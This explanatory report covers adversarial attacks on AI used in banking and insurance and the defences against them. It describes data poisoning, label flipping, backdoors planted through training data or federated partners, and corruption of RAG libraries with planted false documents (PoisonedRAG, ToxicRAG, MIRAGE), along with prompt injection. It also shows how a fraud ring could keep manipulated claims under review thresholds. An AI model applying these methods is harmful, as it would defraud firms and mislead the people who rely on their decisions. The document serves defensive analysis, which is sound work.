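# Adversarial manipulation of AI in banking and insurance, and how downstream systems handle the errors

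## How AI output becomes a payment, a loan or a claim decision

Adversarial manipulation of AI in banking and insurance means deliberately corrupting the data that a firm's models learn from or read, so that a model gives a wrong output that benefits the attacker. The firm usually loses money one step later, when a bank's software grants a loan based on a wrong credit score or an insurer's payment system pays a misread invoice. Securing the firm therefore means checking both the model and everything that acts on its output.

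An *AI component* is a model, with its inputs and settings, that does one step in a business process. A *downstream system* receives the component's output and acts on it. It is usually software, but sometimes a person following a procedure. Banks and insurers use the term *straight-through processing* when a case runs from start to finish with no human decision.

A hypothetical motor insurer receives 100,000 claims a year. Customers upload photos of the damage and a garage's repair estimate, and an AI component reads both and gives an amount. If the amount is below 2,500 euros, the payment system pays it and no employee opens the file. The system pays 60,000 claims a year this way, and the other 40,000 go to claims handlers. The AI's amount determines both how much the insurer pays and whether anyone reviews the claim, so someone who can manipulate the amount can also avoid review.

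### What the components do, and who acts on the result

The EU's banking regulator, the EBA (2025), reports that banks use AI for tasks such as detecting abnormal transaction patterns, modelling risk and supporting customers, including through chatbots. Firms use the resulting scores, labels and text in very different ways.

A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's data to estimate the chance of default. A rule then compares the estimate with a cut-off to decide whether to approve the application, and often sets the credit limit and interest rate too. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest lenders, held workshops on credit scoring with 13 of those banks. The ECB (2025) reported that people at these banks still make the credit decisions, using the score as support, although the banks sometimes automate decisions on small retail loans. It warned against generalising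 from so small a sample.

Fraud models score payments in real time. In the same 13 banks, expert investigators follow up the alerts these models raise. Nobody reviews a payment that raises no alert, so even careful follow-up misses an attack that stops the model from raising one. Money-laundering alerts have the same weakness wherever staff look only at what the model has flagged.

AI document readers pull an amount, a name or a date out of an invoice, a medical report or a cheque and write it into a database field. Unless the firm records where the value came from, later software cannot distinguish it from one that a clerk typed and checked. Insurers began using generative AI, which produces text or images, for this general kind of work. In DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary of a survey by the EU's insurance regulator, internal uses such as document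 analysis, data extraction and decision support make up 64% of the total, and customer-facing applications make up the other 36%.

Lemonade, a US insurer built around bots, gives the fullest public description of claims triage in its annual report for 2025. A claims bot takes 96% of first notices of loss without an employee. It settles claims within its authority and passes the rest, along with any that raise a concern, to human specialists. The specialist sees instructions for next steps and, when possible, a coverage determination and alerts of suspicious activity. Human review is therefore another downstream system, and it starts from what the software has already concluded.

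Some customer assistants act on accounts as well as answering questions about them. Lemonade's service bot receives requests to change payment methods and update coverage amounts, and the bot platform handles over half of all customer inquiries without a person.

In trading, models turn prices and news into signals, and a trader or an execution program turns those signals into orders. Large firms have so far kept people at the last step. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese digest of Financial Times reporting, names JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the firms that do not let AI decide trades on its own.

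### How many cases no person decides

Most financial firms now use AI somewhere in their business. The ECB said in February 2026 that more than 85% of the large banks it supervises use AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, received answers from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of them use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. However, the regulators say that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit the comparison.

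The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) that 81% of surveyed firms worldwide were adopting AI at some level. Outside the back office, customer support was the most common use at 74%, followed by fraud detection at 57% and credit-risk modelling at 54%. Those shares include pilots, and more than half of the financial firms in the sample are fintechs, which adopt faster than banks and insurers. European insurers are at an earlier stage. In EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), nearly two-thirds of 347 companies in 25 countries use generative AI, but most remain at the proof-of-concept stage.

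None of this measures how often a person makes the decision, though the UK survey comes closer. In it, 105 firms gave detailed answers about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. According to DIGIT, 80% of these firms have deployed agents, and the same share use them to support human decisions. In 46% of firms, agents execute actions within predefined rules. In 22%, they act with some autonomy but need human approval for certain actions, and in 2% they are broadly autonomous. No more than 9% expect to use agents within a year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes.

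The 2% is not reassuring on its own, because it would exclude the invented motor insurer. "Pay if the amount is below 2,500 euros" is a predefined rule, and a plain scoring model with a cut-off behind it may not count as an agent at all. The Stack reported from the 2024 edition of the survey that one AI use case in 50 made fully autonomous decisions, while a further 55% involved some degree of automated decision-making. The matching 2% figures do not show that autonomy has stayed the same since then, because the 2024 number is a share of use cases and the 2026 number is a share of firms.

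A few companies disclose in filings how much they automate. Lemonade automated roughly 55% of its claims from start to finish as of December 2025. Upstart (2026), a US marketplace that connects borrowers with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans are fully automated "with no human intervention by Upstart", though the lenders' own staff may still be involved. Both companies promote their automation to investors and are probably near the top of the range. Their figures show that straight-through processing of most cases is an ordinary way to run a lending or claims business today, and that the 60% in the motor example is plausible.

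The figures that matter for a particular firm are the number of cases and the amount of money that pass each hand-off without a person deciding, and the firm has to count these itself. At the motor insurer, the ceiling is 60,000 payments a year of just under 2,500 euros each, or about 150 million euros.

### Where an attacker can write

An outsider can influence an AI component through its training data, the documents it retrieves, the text it processes while running, or the individual case it is assessing.

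*Data poisoning* means altering the data on which a firm trains or retrains a model, so that the model later errs. It can create a *backdoor*, a learned fault that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. A firm is more exposed when it draws on a wider range of data. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 reports that the company trains its model on more than 100 million repayment events and updated it throughout the year. A major update at the end of 2025 also linked data on past applicants to loans they took elsewhere. The added data made the model more accurate, especially on loans that Upstart had not previously won, but it also means that the model learns about borrowers partly from loans outside the company's own lending.

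Language models that use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG) answer from documents fetched for each question. *Retrieval corruption* means planting or altering documents so that the system fetches them and answers wrongly. A related method, *information injection*, plants false statements that contain no instructions in a source the model treats as evidence. For example, an attacker could plant a fake news item about a company's earnings.

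*Prompt injection* is text that a language model follows as an instruction against its operator's intent. It is *indirect* when it appears in material the model was given to read, such as an invoice or an email. FS-ISAC's *Adversarial AI Frameworks* (2024), a threat catalogue from the financial industry's body for sharing cyber intelligence, also describes recursive injection, which makes one model produce output that contains an instruction for another. This matters when models are chained, because the downstream system also becomes a target.

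*Evasion* alters a single input so that the model misclassifies it, without changing the model itself. Luciano, Cattaneo and Kenett (2023), in *Adversarial AI in Insurance*, describe a case from their companion work on health insurance. A small change to an X-ray image made a model classify a benign tumour as malignant, which would entitle the patient to a much larger payment, and the human eye could not tell the two images apart. They expect slightly altered photos of car damage to have the same effect, but they argue this by analogy and did not test it. In January 2023, they also judged text-based applications "quite sheltered" from attack for the time being. Those applications are no longer sheltered, because language models can now take instructions from the text they read.

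A more complete catalogue arranges attacks by the stage of a model's life. Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Meets Wall Street*, sort seventeen subtypes into three stages:

- Training and updating covers three forms of data poisoning (of labels, of features and of whole records) and three of model poisoning. The latter threatens banks that train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of customer data. One participant can send corrupted updates, and the central server may not inspect the data behind them.
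- Deployment and inference covers four forms of evasion, from hand-made edits of an input to changes worked out on a substitute model and carried over to the real one.
- Operation and monitoring covers four forms of prompt injection, graded from single characters up to instructions hidden in outside sources, and three uses of deepfakes against identity checks.

The survey is useful as a checklist, mostly because it prompts firms to consider retraining and shared models, which people who think of attacks as bad inputs tend to forget. It covers retrieved documents that carry instructions, but has no separate subtype for planted falsehoods that contain no instructions. Because it reviews the research literature, it shows what is possible, not how often it happens. Zeng and colleagues note that proprietary data limit reproduction and that researchers have tested many defences only on simplified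 benchmarks. Their account of the damage is the most relevant part for downstream systems. Model outputs trigger automatic steps such as blocking a transaction, approving credit or rebalancing a portfolio, and then return as inputs to later decisions, so a small deviation can persist and grow.

### Why an attack is not just another model error

Every model makes mistakes, and insurers budget for them. Suppose the motor insurer's component misjudges 1% of the 60,000 automatic claims by 300 euros each, half too high and half too low. The insurer makes 600 wrong payments, but the overpayments and underpayments roughly cancel out.

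Suppose a fraud ring submits 50 claims, each with 400 euros of real damage, and gets the component to read the damage as 2,400 euros. The insurer overpays by 100,000 euros, but the error rate only rises from 1.00% to 1.08%, too small a change to notice in a quarterly report.

Unlike chance, the ring chose the cases so that every error ran in its favour and stayed under the threshold, and it repeated what worked. It can also adapt to a fix, which ordinary errors do not do. If the insurer blocks one method, the ring will try another. Researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produce the result the study defines as success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5% and 20 attempts, that comes to 64%. After the first success, the attacker's chance is no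 longer 5%, because the method that just worked may well work again. A low success rate protects a firm only if attempts are expensive or someone notices the failures.

*Model validation*, a bank's or insurer's periodic review of a whole model, gives less protection against manipulation than it seems to, because it typically measures performance over a sample of cases and an attacker's inputs are not drawn from that sample. An *output check* tests one output before anything acts on it, for instance by comparing the AI amount with an independent price list. If the check itself breaks down or cannot run, a system that *fails closed* stops the case or refers it to a person, while one that *fails open* lets the case proceed.

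The model's confidence is a poor substitute for such a check. Luciano and colleagues cite an experiment in which a network labelled a photo "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. An insurer that pays automatically whenever the model is confident would have accepted the altered image but not the original.

### Mapping a chain

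Before protecting anything, a firm needs to know what can reach each AI component and what the component's output triggers. One table per component is enough. For each input, it records who can write to it and what an outsider would need to do so. For each consumer of the output, it records what the consumer does and whether the firm can undo it. The table below covers the motor insurer's component, with some invented details: the component uses a library of parts prices and repair guidelines, an outside vendor supplies the base model, and the insurer retrains it on settled claims.

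| Part of the chain | Who can write to it, or what it does with the output | Cost to an outsider, or whether the firm can undo the act |
|---|---|---|
| Input: damage photos | Any policyholder who files a claim | Very low: one policy, then almost nothing per attempt |
| Input: repair estimate | The garage, and the customer who forwards the file | Low; higher if the insurer accepts estimates only directly from garages it knows |
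| Input: parts and repair library | Staff, suppliers, publishers of any page the library copies | Moderate: needs a supplier's access or a copied page |
| Input: settled claims used for retraining | Every past claimant indirectly; handlers who enter corrections | Moderate and slow: needs many accepted claims over months |
| Input: base model and its updates | The vendor | High: needs a breach or an insider at the vendor |
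| Consumer: payment system | Pays amounts below 2,500 euros | Hard to undo: the insurer must get the money back from the payee |
| Consumer: claims handler | Decides the other 40,000 claims with the AI amount on screen | Easy until the handler approves, then as hard as any payment |
| Consumer: reserving | Adds the amount to the estimate of future claim costs | Yes, by recalculating, once someone knows which amounts were wrong |
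| Consumer: training store | Keeps the paid amount as a correct example | Only if records link each claim to the model versions trained on it |

The most urgent work is where an input that is easy to manipulate leads to an action that is hard to undo, with no person in between. In this system, that is the path from photo to payment. The library comes next. Writing to it is harder, but a false price there affects every claim that involves the part, while a doctored photo affects only one claim.

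The training store appears both as a consumer of the model's output and, under another name, as an input. That loop is easy to miss when separate teams own the two ends. A fraudulent payment that nobody catches becomes training data for the next version of the model. Shared databases create the same problem between applications. At Lemonade, all customer data go into a single platform used by six applications, including sales, claims, customer service and fraud detection, so a map of any one application has to include what the other five write to the platform.

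Firms often cannot fill in the vendor row on their own. Outside suppliers provide 39% of the AI systems that UK firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those the firms consider highly material, according to DIGIT. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of their third-party systems, and 81% rely mainly on the vendor's own assurances, according to 凤凰网. For those firms, an honest entry would be "unknown", which is a reason to treat the output as unverified whatever the vendor has promised in the contract.

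## Protecting the data that models learn from

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model by tampering with records the firm will later train it on, such as a motor insurer's settled claims. The attacker needs access to those records but not to the model.

### The attacker's problem

To train a model, a firm searches for the parameters (the model's internal numbers) that give the smallest error on past records. The attacker tries to supply records that make this normal search end at a model with useful errors. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

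choose δ in Δ to maximise L(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises ℓ(D ∪ D_δ, θ)

D is the clean training data, and D_δ is the set of records the attacker has added or altered. δ is the alterations the attacker chooses, and Δ is the set of all alterations the attacker can make. In the inner problem, the firm trains on all of this data and finds the parameters θ* that minimize the training error ℓ. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the alterations that maximize the trained model's error L on a set of cases V. An attacker who cares only about certain cases, such as claims from one garage, includes only those cases in V.

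A simple fraud rule shows how the two levels interact. Suppose an insurer flags every claim above a cut-off set halfway between the largest legitimate claim and the smallest fraudulent claim on record. If these are 1,000 and 2,000 euros, the cut-off is 1,500. An attacker submits a fraudulent claim for 1,490 euros. The insurer pays it and records it as legitimate, so the next retraining moves the cut-off to 1,745. A claim for 1,740 then moves it to 1,870, and one for 1,860 moves it to 1,930. The inner problem is the insurer's midpoint calculation, and the outer problem is the attacker's choice of an amount that will not be flagged.

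Real models are harder to manipulate, because the attacker must retrain the model to test each candidate set of records. Even choosing the best labels to flip is computationally intractable, according to Cinà and colleagues, so attackers use shortcuts. They also rarely have the firm's model, but they can train a substitute on similar data and use it to choose the records, since records that cause errors in one model often cause errors in another.

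### Wrong labels

A label is the answer attached to a training record, such as "fraud" or "legitimate". Label flipping changes only that answer. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (Kure, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tests this on a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, using one million insurance claims. Flipping 5% of the labels at random reduced recall, the share of frauds that the model catches, from 88% to 47%.

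Suppose that 500 of the motor insurer's 100,000 claims are fraudulent. The model would catch 440 of them at 88% recall, but only 235 at 47%. False alarms also rose in the experiment, from 0.5% to 2.8% of genuine claims. At the insurer, that would mean about 2,800 false alarms a year instead of 500. Investigators would open about three times as many files and find roughly half as much fraud.

Kure and colleagues do not say where the claims data in their experiment came from, and they describe the attack in two ways: as flipping 5% of fraud and non-fraud labels, and as flipping 5% of fraud labels only. If 2% of the million claims are fraudulent, flipping only fraud labels produces 1,000 wrong records. Flipping both kinds produces 50,000, and the genuine claims now marked as fraud (49,000) would outnumber the correctly marked frauds (19,000). They also report that accuracy fell to 74.5%, which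 is inconsistent with their figures for recall, false alarms and precision (the share of flagged claims that are really fraudulent). Those figures imply an accuracy of about 95%. The drop in recall illustrates the danger of wrong labels, but these problems make it unreliable as a forecast for insurers.

An attacker who chooses carefully which labels to change may need to change fewer. Zeng and colleagues summarise an experiment by Gallagher and colleagues (2022) on models that learn buy and sell signals from public stock and futures prices. Gallagher's team ranked past trades by how much money each would have made in a simulation, then used the ranking to decide which labels to swap. Swapping 10% of the labels increased trading losses by more than 130%. The team used real prices but did not attack a firm's trading system. A trading firm typically computes such labels itself from later prices,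 so an outsider would first have to break into its data store to change them.

### Altered features and backdoors

An attacker can also leave the labels correct and alter the features, the facts in each record that the model uses to predict the label. For instance, inflating the account balances of borrowers who later repay could distort the weight a credit model gives to balances. There is little evidence from finance. Zeng and colleagues cite an attack by Alfeld and colleagues (2016) that produced false spikes in forecasts of real natural-gas prices, but it altered the recent values fed to a fixed forecasting model, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning. They also cite an attack that disrupted the grouping of similar records in image and text collections. They expect it to work against money-laundering detection, where software groups related accounts, but the experiments did not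 test this.

To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to some training records and gives them the label the attacker wants, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that label. Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues did this with bank customers' transaction histories in *Hiding Backdoors Within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2024, first released in 2023). The trigger was a short pattern of purchases at the end of a history. They poisoned 10% of the training records in three open datasets of real customers, the largest with about 720,000 histories.

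Changing only the training data gave uneven results, and some runs produced no working backdoor. The attack worked better when the attacker also controlled the training. In one version, the attacker took a clean model and altered only the numbers that represent the trigger purchases. The altered model's accuracy on ordinary customers matched the clean model's to three decimal places in all twelve combinations of dataset and model type. On the largest dataset, the trigger produced the attacker's answer for 82% to 86% of customers. On the other two, the figure ranged from 41% to 76%, and the low end is hardly a success because the clean models were already wrong about 40% of the time.

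These models predicted customers' age groups, their marital status and whether they would leave the bank, so the study does not show how the attack would affect a fraud or credit model. The best-hidden versions of the attack require control of the training process, so the threat comes mainly from suppliers. A firm that buys a model has no clean copy to compare it with.

Overall performance scores are a poor measure of the harm a backdoor does. *A comparative analysis of backdoor and label flipping attacks* tested random forests and two related model types, and scored how well each still separated the classes, with 1 as a perfect score. The most robust combination, a random forest with a backdoor, scored 0.89, while the worst, an AdaBoost model with flipped labels, scored 0.62. The paper concludes that label flipping has the greater impact, which holds for average performance, but a backdoor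 is meant to leave that intact.

For language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training text. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported training models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included poisoned documents. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. This undermines the argument that a model is safe because an attacker could supply only a tiny fraction of its training text. However, when triggered, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the experiment used no financial data, so it does not show that 250 documents could make a claims assistant approve false invoices.

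### How undetected fraud becomes training data

An outsider usually cannot edit a bank's labels, but the bank may mislabel the attacker's records itself. If it labels every payment that raised no alert as legitimate, any fraud the model misses enters the next training set as a legitimate payment. The retrained model is then less likely to flag similar payments, and the attacker can try larger ones.

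*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this with about a million real transfers made from an Italian bank between 2012 and 2015. In the simulation, the attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers, can see their past payments and can send money in their names. The attacker uses a substitute fraud model, trained on older transfers, to pick payments that resemble each victim's habits. The bank retrains its own model every one or two weeks on the payments it has let through. When the bank flags a payment, it freezes that victim's account.

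Paladini's team simulated two months of the attack against six types of fraud model. An attacker with little or no knowledge of the bank's model stole between 42,000 and 388,000 euros on average, depending on the model and how fast the amounts rose. The bank eventually froze the accounts of 53% to 91% of the victims, often after money had left. An attacker with complete knowledge of the model was never caught and stole up to 1.03 million euros.

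In an ordinary test beforehand, each of the six models caught 90% to 94% of frauds. Yet an attacker who knew nothing about the bank's model and quickly raised the amounts took 65,000 euros from the random forest and 350,000 from a support vector machine, a simpler model that separates the classes with a single boundary. A validation report based on the ordinary test would not have shown that difference.

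Almost all the frauds in the data were synthetic. The attacker's substitute model learned from the same bank's transfers, which probably made it more accurate than a real criminal's would be. The simulations also did not include a case where the bank left its model unchanged, so they cannot show how much money was lost because retraining weakened the model and how much the attacker would have taken anyway through evasion.

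Zhan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of repeated retraining, though only on artificial data. Zeng and colleagues report that Zhan's team took a model that sorts points on a plane into two classes and added a few malicious records to its training data in each round. The model misclassified 0% of points after the first round, 0.21% after the fifth, 0.73% after the tenth and 30% after the fifteenth. Nobody has shown that a credit or fraud model would fail as quickly, but these results show why a firm cannot assume an update is safe just because the previous ten looked harmless.

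No one seems to have publicly documented deliberate poisoning of a model in use at a bank or insurer. The real incidents listed by Cinà and colleagues involve chatbots, search suggestions and image search. *AM Best Warns of Emerging AI Threat to Insurance Data Integrity* (2025), a news item about an article in the insurance rating agency's magazine, calls poisoning a potential vulnerability. The absence of cases is weak evidence of safety, because a firm whose training data includes undetected fraud would have trouble telling deliberate poisoning from ordinary fraud it had missed.

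### Models that several institutions train together

In federated learning, banks train a shared fraud model by sending parameter changes to a central server, which combines them and returns an updated model to every bank. The server usually ignores or limits extreme changes, so a dishonest participant will try to send small ones.

Small changes can still do damage if they always point the same way. Differences between honest banks partly cancel out from round to round. Over 100 rounds, random steps of size 1 typically move a parameter by about 10, while steps of the same size in one direction move it by 100. Zeng and colleagues describe an attack by Xie and colleagues that used this effect to reduce models to random guessing on five test datasets, despite methods that limit the influence of unusual updates. The server can look for this attack by tracking the direction of each participant's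 updates over many rounds, but other attacks imitate the statistics of honest updates to pass such tests.

Partners can also plant backdoors. In some joint credit models, one institution knows who defaulted and a partner adds other data about the same customers. Chen and colleagues (2024), also cited in the survey, showed that a dishonest partner can infer enough about the hidden default labels to plant a trigger. On data from the US lender LendingClub, the trigger worked in more than 90% of attempts without reducing the model's overall performance. This is the closest test to a real lending decision, but it took place in a laboratory, not a working consortium.

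### Recording where each record came from

The first defence is to keep a history of every training record, showing who supplied it, who or what assigned its label and when, and which versions of the model trained on it. The insurer can also store a digital fingerprint of each approved dataset to detect later edits. If it suspects one garage, it can retrain the model without that garage's claims and see whether decisions on other claims change. Without the history, it cannot tell which records to remove, and restoring an earlier model may only bring back one trained on data from an earlier stage of the same attack.

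Kure and colleagues cite work by Baracaldo and colleagues (2017), who used the origin of records to filter out malicious ones and detected more poisoning than existing methods did. Kure and colleagues caution that firms may lack complete histories and that nobody has evaluated the method on large datasets. The main burden is engineering work across every system that feeds the training store, and vendors may refuse to provide the same detail about their data.

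A record can be false even when its history is complete. In the Italian simulation, provenance checks would have flagged none of the fraudulent transfers, because each came from a real customer's account through the bank's own system.

### Delaying and auditing labels

Firms should therefore distinguish payments that someone has confirmed as legitimate from those that nobody has questioned. A bank can hold unquestioned payments out of training for, say, 90 days, which gives customers time to notice missing money. In the Italian simulation, that wait would have kept all of the attacker's payments out of the training data for the full two months, though it would not have stopped the payments themselves.

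Waiting makes the model slower to learn new customer habits, which can increase false alarms. The bank can limit this by adding confirmed frauds immediately and delaying only the "legitimate" labels, although it then has to correct for the extra weight that recent frauds receive.

Delay does not help with fraud that nobody will report, such as a policyholder inflating a repair bill. To find it, the insurer needs an audit, in which staff investigate a random sample of the claims that the model passed. Assume the motor insurer audits 5% of its 60,000 automatic payments, or 3,000 a year, and that all the frauds its model misses are among those 60,000. The audit would find about 3 of the 60 frauds that the healthy model misses, or about 13 of the 265 that the poisoned model misses. It would also have a 92% chance of including at least one of the 50 claims from the fraud ring described earlier.

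The sample has to be random, because staff who check only flagged claims will never see the ones the model has learned not to flag. At one hour per claim, the audit takes 3,000 hours, the work of nearly two full-time employees. It also depends on the auditors' judgement, so they should decide each claim before they see the AI's amount. They will still miss a fraud that looks genuine to an expert, and they may accept a backdoor record whose label is correct.

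### Keeping a trusted hold-out set

A hold-out set is a group of cases that the firm keeps out of training and uses only to test new models. For the set to reveal poisoning, experts need to check its labels, and the firm needs to strictly limit who can change them. The firm should also choose cases from before any suspected attack, or investigate newer ones individually. If it sets aside a random part of the current training data, the test will contain the same false labels and the poisoned model may score well.

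The firm should measure recall and false alarms separately rather than relying on overall accuracy, because when 1% of payments are fraudulent, a model that approves everything is 99% accurate. The set also needs enough confirmed frauds to measure recall precisely. With 500 frauds, a measured recall of 88% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a fall to 47%. With 50, the margin is about 9 points, and the effect of a modest attack would be too small to detect.

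The set needs to be renewed regularly because customers and fraudsters change their behaviour, and expert checking is expensive. It also gives little protection against targeted attacks. A model that has become lenient towards 30 customers can perform normally on everyone else, and the set won't reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger.

### Comparing each model with earlier ones

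Before releasing a new version, the firm can run the old and new models on the same recent cases and have staff review the decisions that changed. This can reveal problems that don't show up in average scores. If the new model approves 200 claims that the old one flagged, and 40 of them come from one garage, the insurer has a reason to investigate even though overall recall has barely changed.

Comparing each new model only with the previous version allows slow drift. In Zhan's experiment, a rule that rejects any model more than one percentage point worse than its predecessor would have rejected nothing in the first ten rounds. It would have rejected a model at some point in the next five, since the error rose by 29 points, but by then the training data would have contained more than ten rounds of malicious records. Firms should also compare each candidate with a fixed older model whose training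 data they trust. This comparison takes more work over time because legitimate changes accumulate along with suspicious ones.

A well-hidden backdoor passes both comparisons, as the experiment on transaction histories showed, but some are hidden less well. In another version, Ermilova and colleagues built a model with separate parts for ordinary and triggered cases. The part for triggered cases gave the attacker's answer at least 95% of the time on average, but the whole model's decisions matched the clean model's for only 71% to 89% of ordinary customers. A bank that had a clean earlier model could have noticed so many changed decisions, although retraining without an attack also changes some.

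For models from outside suppliers, Cinà and colleagues list methods that inspect a finished model for signs of a backdoor, try to reconstruct its trigger, or filter suspicious inputs during use. Their survey focuses on image models, so the methods may not work on a bank's payment histories.

### Training methods that limit the damage

The last defence changes the training itself. One approach removes records that look unusual, which suits crude poisoning, but the fraudulent transfers in the Italian simulation imitated normal behaviour. Paladini and colleagues tested two such filters and found no consistent benefit. They also tried standard adversarial training, which was developed for images and adds slightly distorted examples with correct labels to the training data.

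The paper's own method creates artificial frauds from real payments. It keeps the amount and time of a legitimate payment, replaces details such as the recipient and the connection, and labels the result as fraud. The bank then adds the examples that its current model fails to catch to its training data. The table shows how the average amount stolen changes compared with no defence. Where there are two figures, they are the best and worst results among the six fraud models.

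| Defence | Attacker does not know the bank's model | Attacker knows its inputs and retraining schedule | Attacker knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter based on neighbouring records | −3% to +30% | −11% to +26% | −17% to +39% |
| Filter based on a neural network | −19% to +46% | −32% to +4% | −19% to +38% |
| Standard adversarial training (one model only) | +13% | −4% | −6% |
| Artificial frauds | −99% to −6% | −100% to −56% | −76% to −24% |

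The increases for the filters probably do not mean that filtering helps the attacker. Paladini's team attributes them to the random choice of victims, and averaged only three runs per setting. The 6% reduction at the low end of their own method's results may also be due to chance. The large reductions are more convincing because they appear for most models and at every level of attacker knowledge.

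Artificial frauds increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. At the motor insurer, 500 false alarms a year would become roughly 570 to 910. The method also requires a clean starting dataset and a correct guess about which details the attacker cannot imitate. The researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the method.

The defence worked mainly by catching the first attempt on each victim. Once a fraudulent payment had passed and entered the training data, the bank still had difficulty detecting later ones. Even with the defence, an attacker who knew the whole system stole between 65,000 and 378,000 euros, and no model flagged any of the payments the attacker submitted.

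## Protecting the documents and news that models consult

Many AI components look up documents or news before they answer, so an attacker who cannot influence a model's training may still be able to influence its answers. A single false document can change an answer the same day, without retraining, if the component retrieves it.

### How a RAG system chooses what to read

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever searches a library of documents for each question. The retriever converts every document into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects close together. It does the same with the question, scores each document by its similarity to the question, and passes the k highest-scoring documents to the language model:

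S(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), f(T))

Q is the question, T is a document, and f is the function that produces their embeddings. The similarity measure, sim, is often the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Suppose an underwriter at a lender asks an assistant for the highest debt-to-income ratio the lender accepts on a mortgage. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable meaning, but this example uses three, which show how much a text is about borrowers' debts, mortgages and fees. The question's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the mortgage policy's is (0.6, 0.8, 0). All the embeddings in this example have a length of about 1, so the cosine is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96.

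| Document | Embedding | Similarity to the question | Mortgage limit it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's memo | (0.90, 0.44, 0) | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mortgage policy | (0.60, 0.80, 0) | 0.96 | 40% |
| Underwriters' training guide | (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.86 | 40% |
| Personal loan policy | (0.80, 0, 0.60) | 0.64 | None |
| Mortgage fee list | (0, 0.60, 0.80) | 0.36 | None |

If k is 3, the model normally reads the mortgage policy, the training guide and the personal loan policy. Once the attacker adds the memo, the memo ranks first and the personal loan policy drops out. The score measures a text's relevance to the question, and a false rule is as relevant as the true one.

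The memo must be retrieved, and it must then make the model answer 55% even though two other documents give 40%. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. The two can conflict, because a document that only repeated the question would rank first but contain no answer, while a bare false claim might rank too low for the model to see. Their attack therefore uses a separate part of the planted text to meet each condition.

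### From five planted documents to one

Zou's team was the first to attack a RAG system by planting texts in its library. In the main test, the attacker could not see the library, the retriever or the language model. The researchers planted five texts per question among 2.68 million genuine ones from Natural Questions, a public set of questions and source texts. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the targeted questions. Five texts made up only about 0.0002% of the library, but they were enough because the retriever searches the whole library and keeps only the closest matches. The team tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and newer models have since replaced them all.

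An attacker who plants five texts can outnumber the genuine documents the model reads. Later attacks need only one text. AuthChain, the method in *One Shot Dominance* (2025), supports the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and an appeal to authority. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as a recent correction to the accepted one. The paper compares the methods on 100 questions from each of three public datasets, using four open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The ranges below cover the four models.

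| Attack, limited to one document per question | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 30–46% | 22–46% | 34–43% |
| AuthChain | 80–83% | 67–70% | 53–61% |
| ToxicRAG | 86–91% | 74–80% | 61–63% |

A false correction is a realistic threat to a lender, because its rules change and its library may hold old versions beside new ones. However, the test libraries were small. The one for Natural Questions held at most 127 genuine passages plus all 100 planted documents, so nearly half of the documents the model read were planted, many of them for other questions. ToxicRAG succeeded least often on the MS-MARCO library, which has about 9,100 genuine passages and is closer to a real one.

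All of these attackers knew the question in advance. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who does not. The attacker starts from a genuine document, uses a language model to guess what people will ask about it, and writes a false version that suits many possible questions. One of the paper's three datasets, FinQA, consists of financial reports. When the attacker falsified a single fact, the retriever fetched the false document for 99.7% of questions, and GPT-4o mini, an older and inexpensive model, then gave the false answer in 95.8% of those cases. When the attacker tried to falsify every fact in a report with one document, the rates were 40.5% and 42.7%, so the attack worked on only about 17% of questions. The attack is therefore more dangerous when it targets a single figure, such as a borrower's total debt.

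Giving the model more documents to read did not help. On Chen's biomedical dataset, raising the number of documents fetched per question from 5 to 20 meant that the false document, when fetched, succeeded less often (63% of the time instead of 78%), because the model also read more genuine text. But the chance of fetching the false document rose from 76% to 95%, so the attack worked on about 60% of questions either way.

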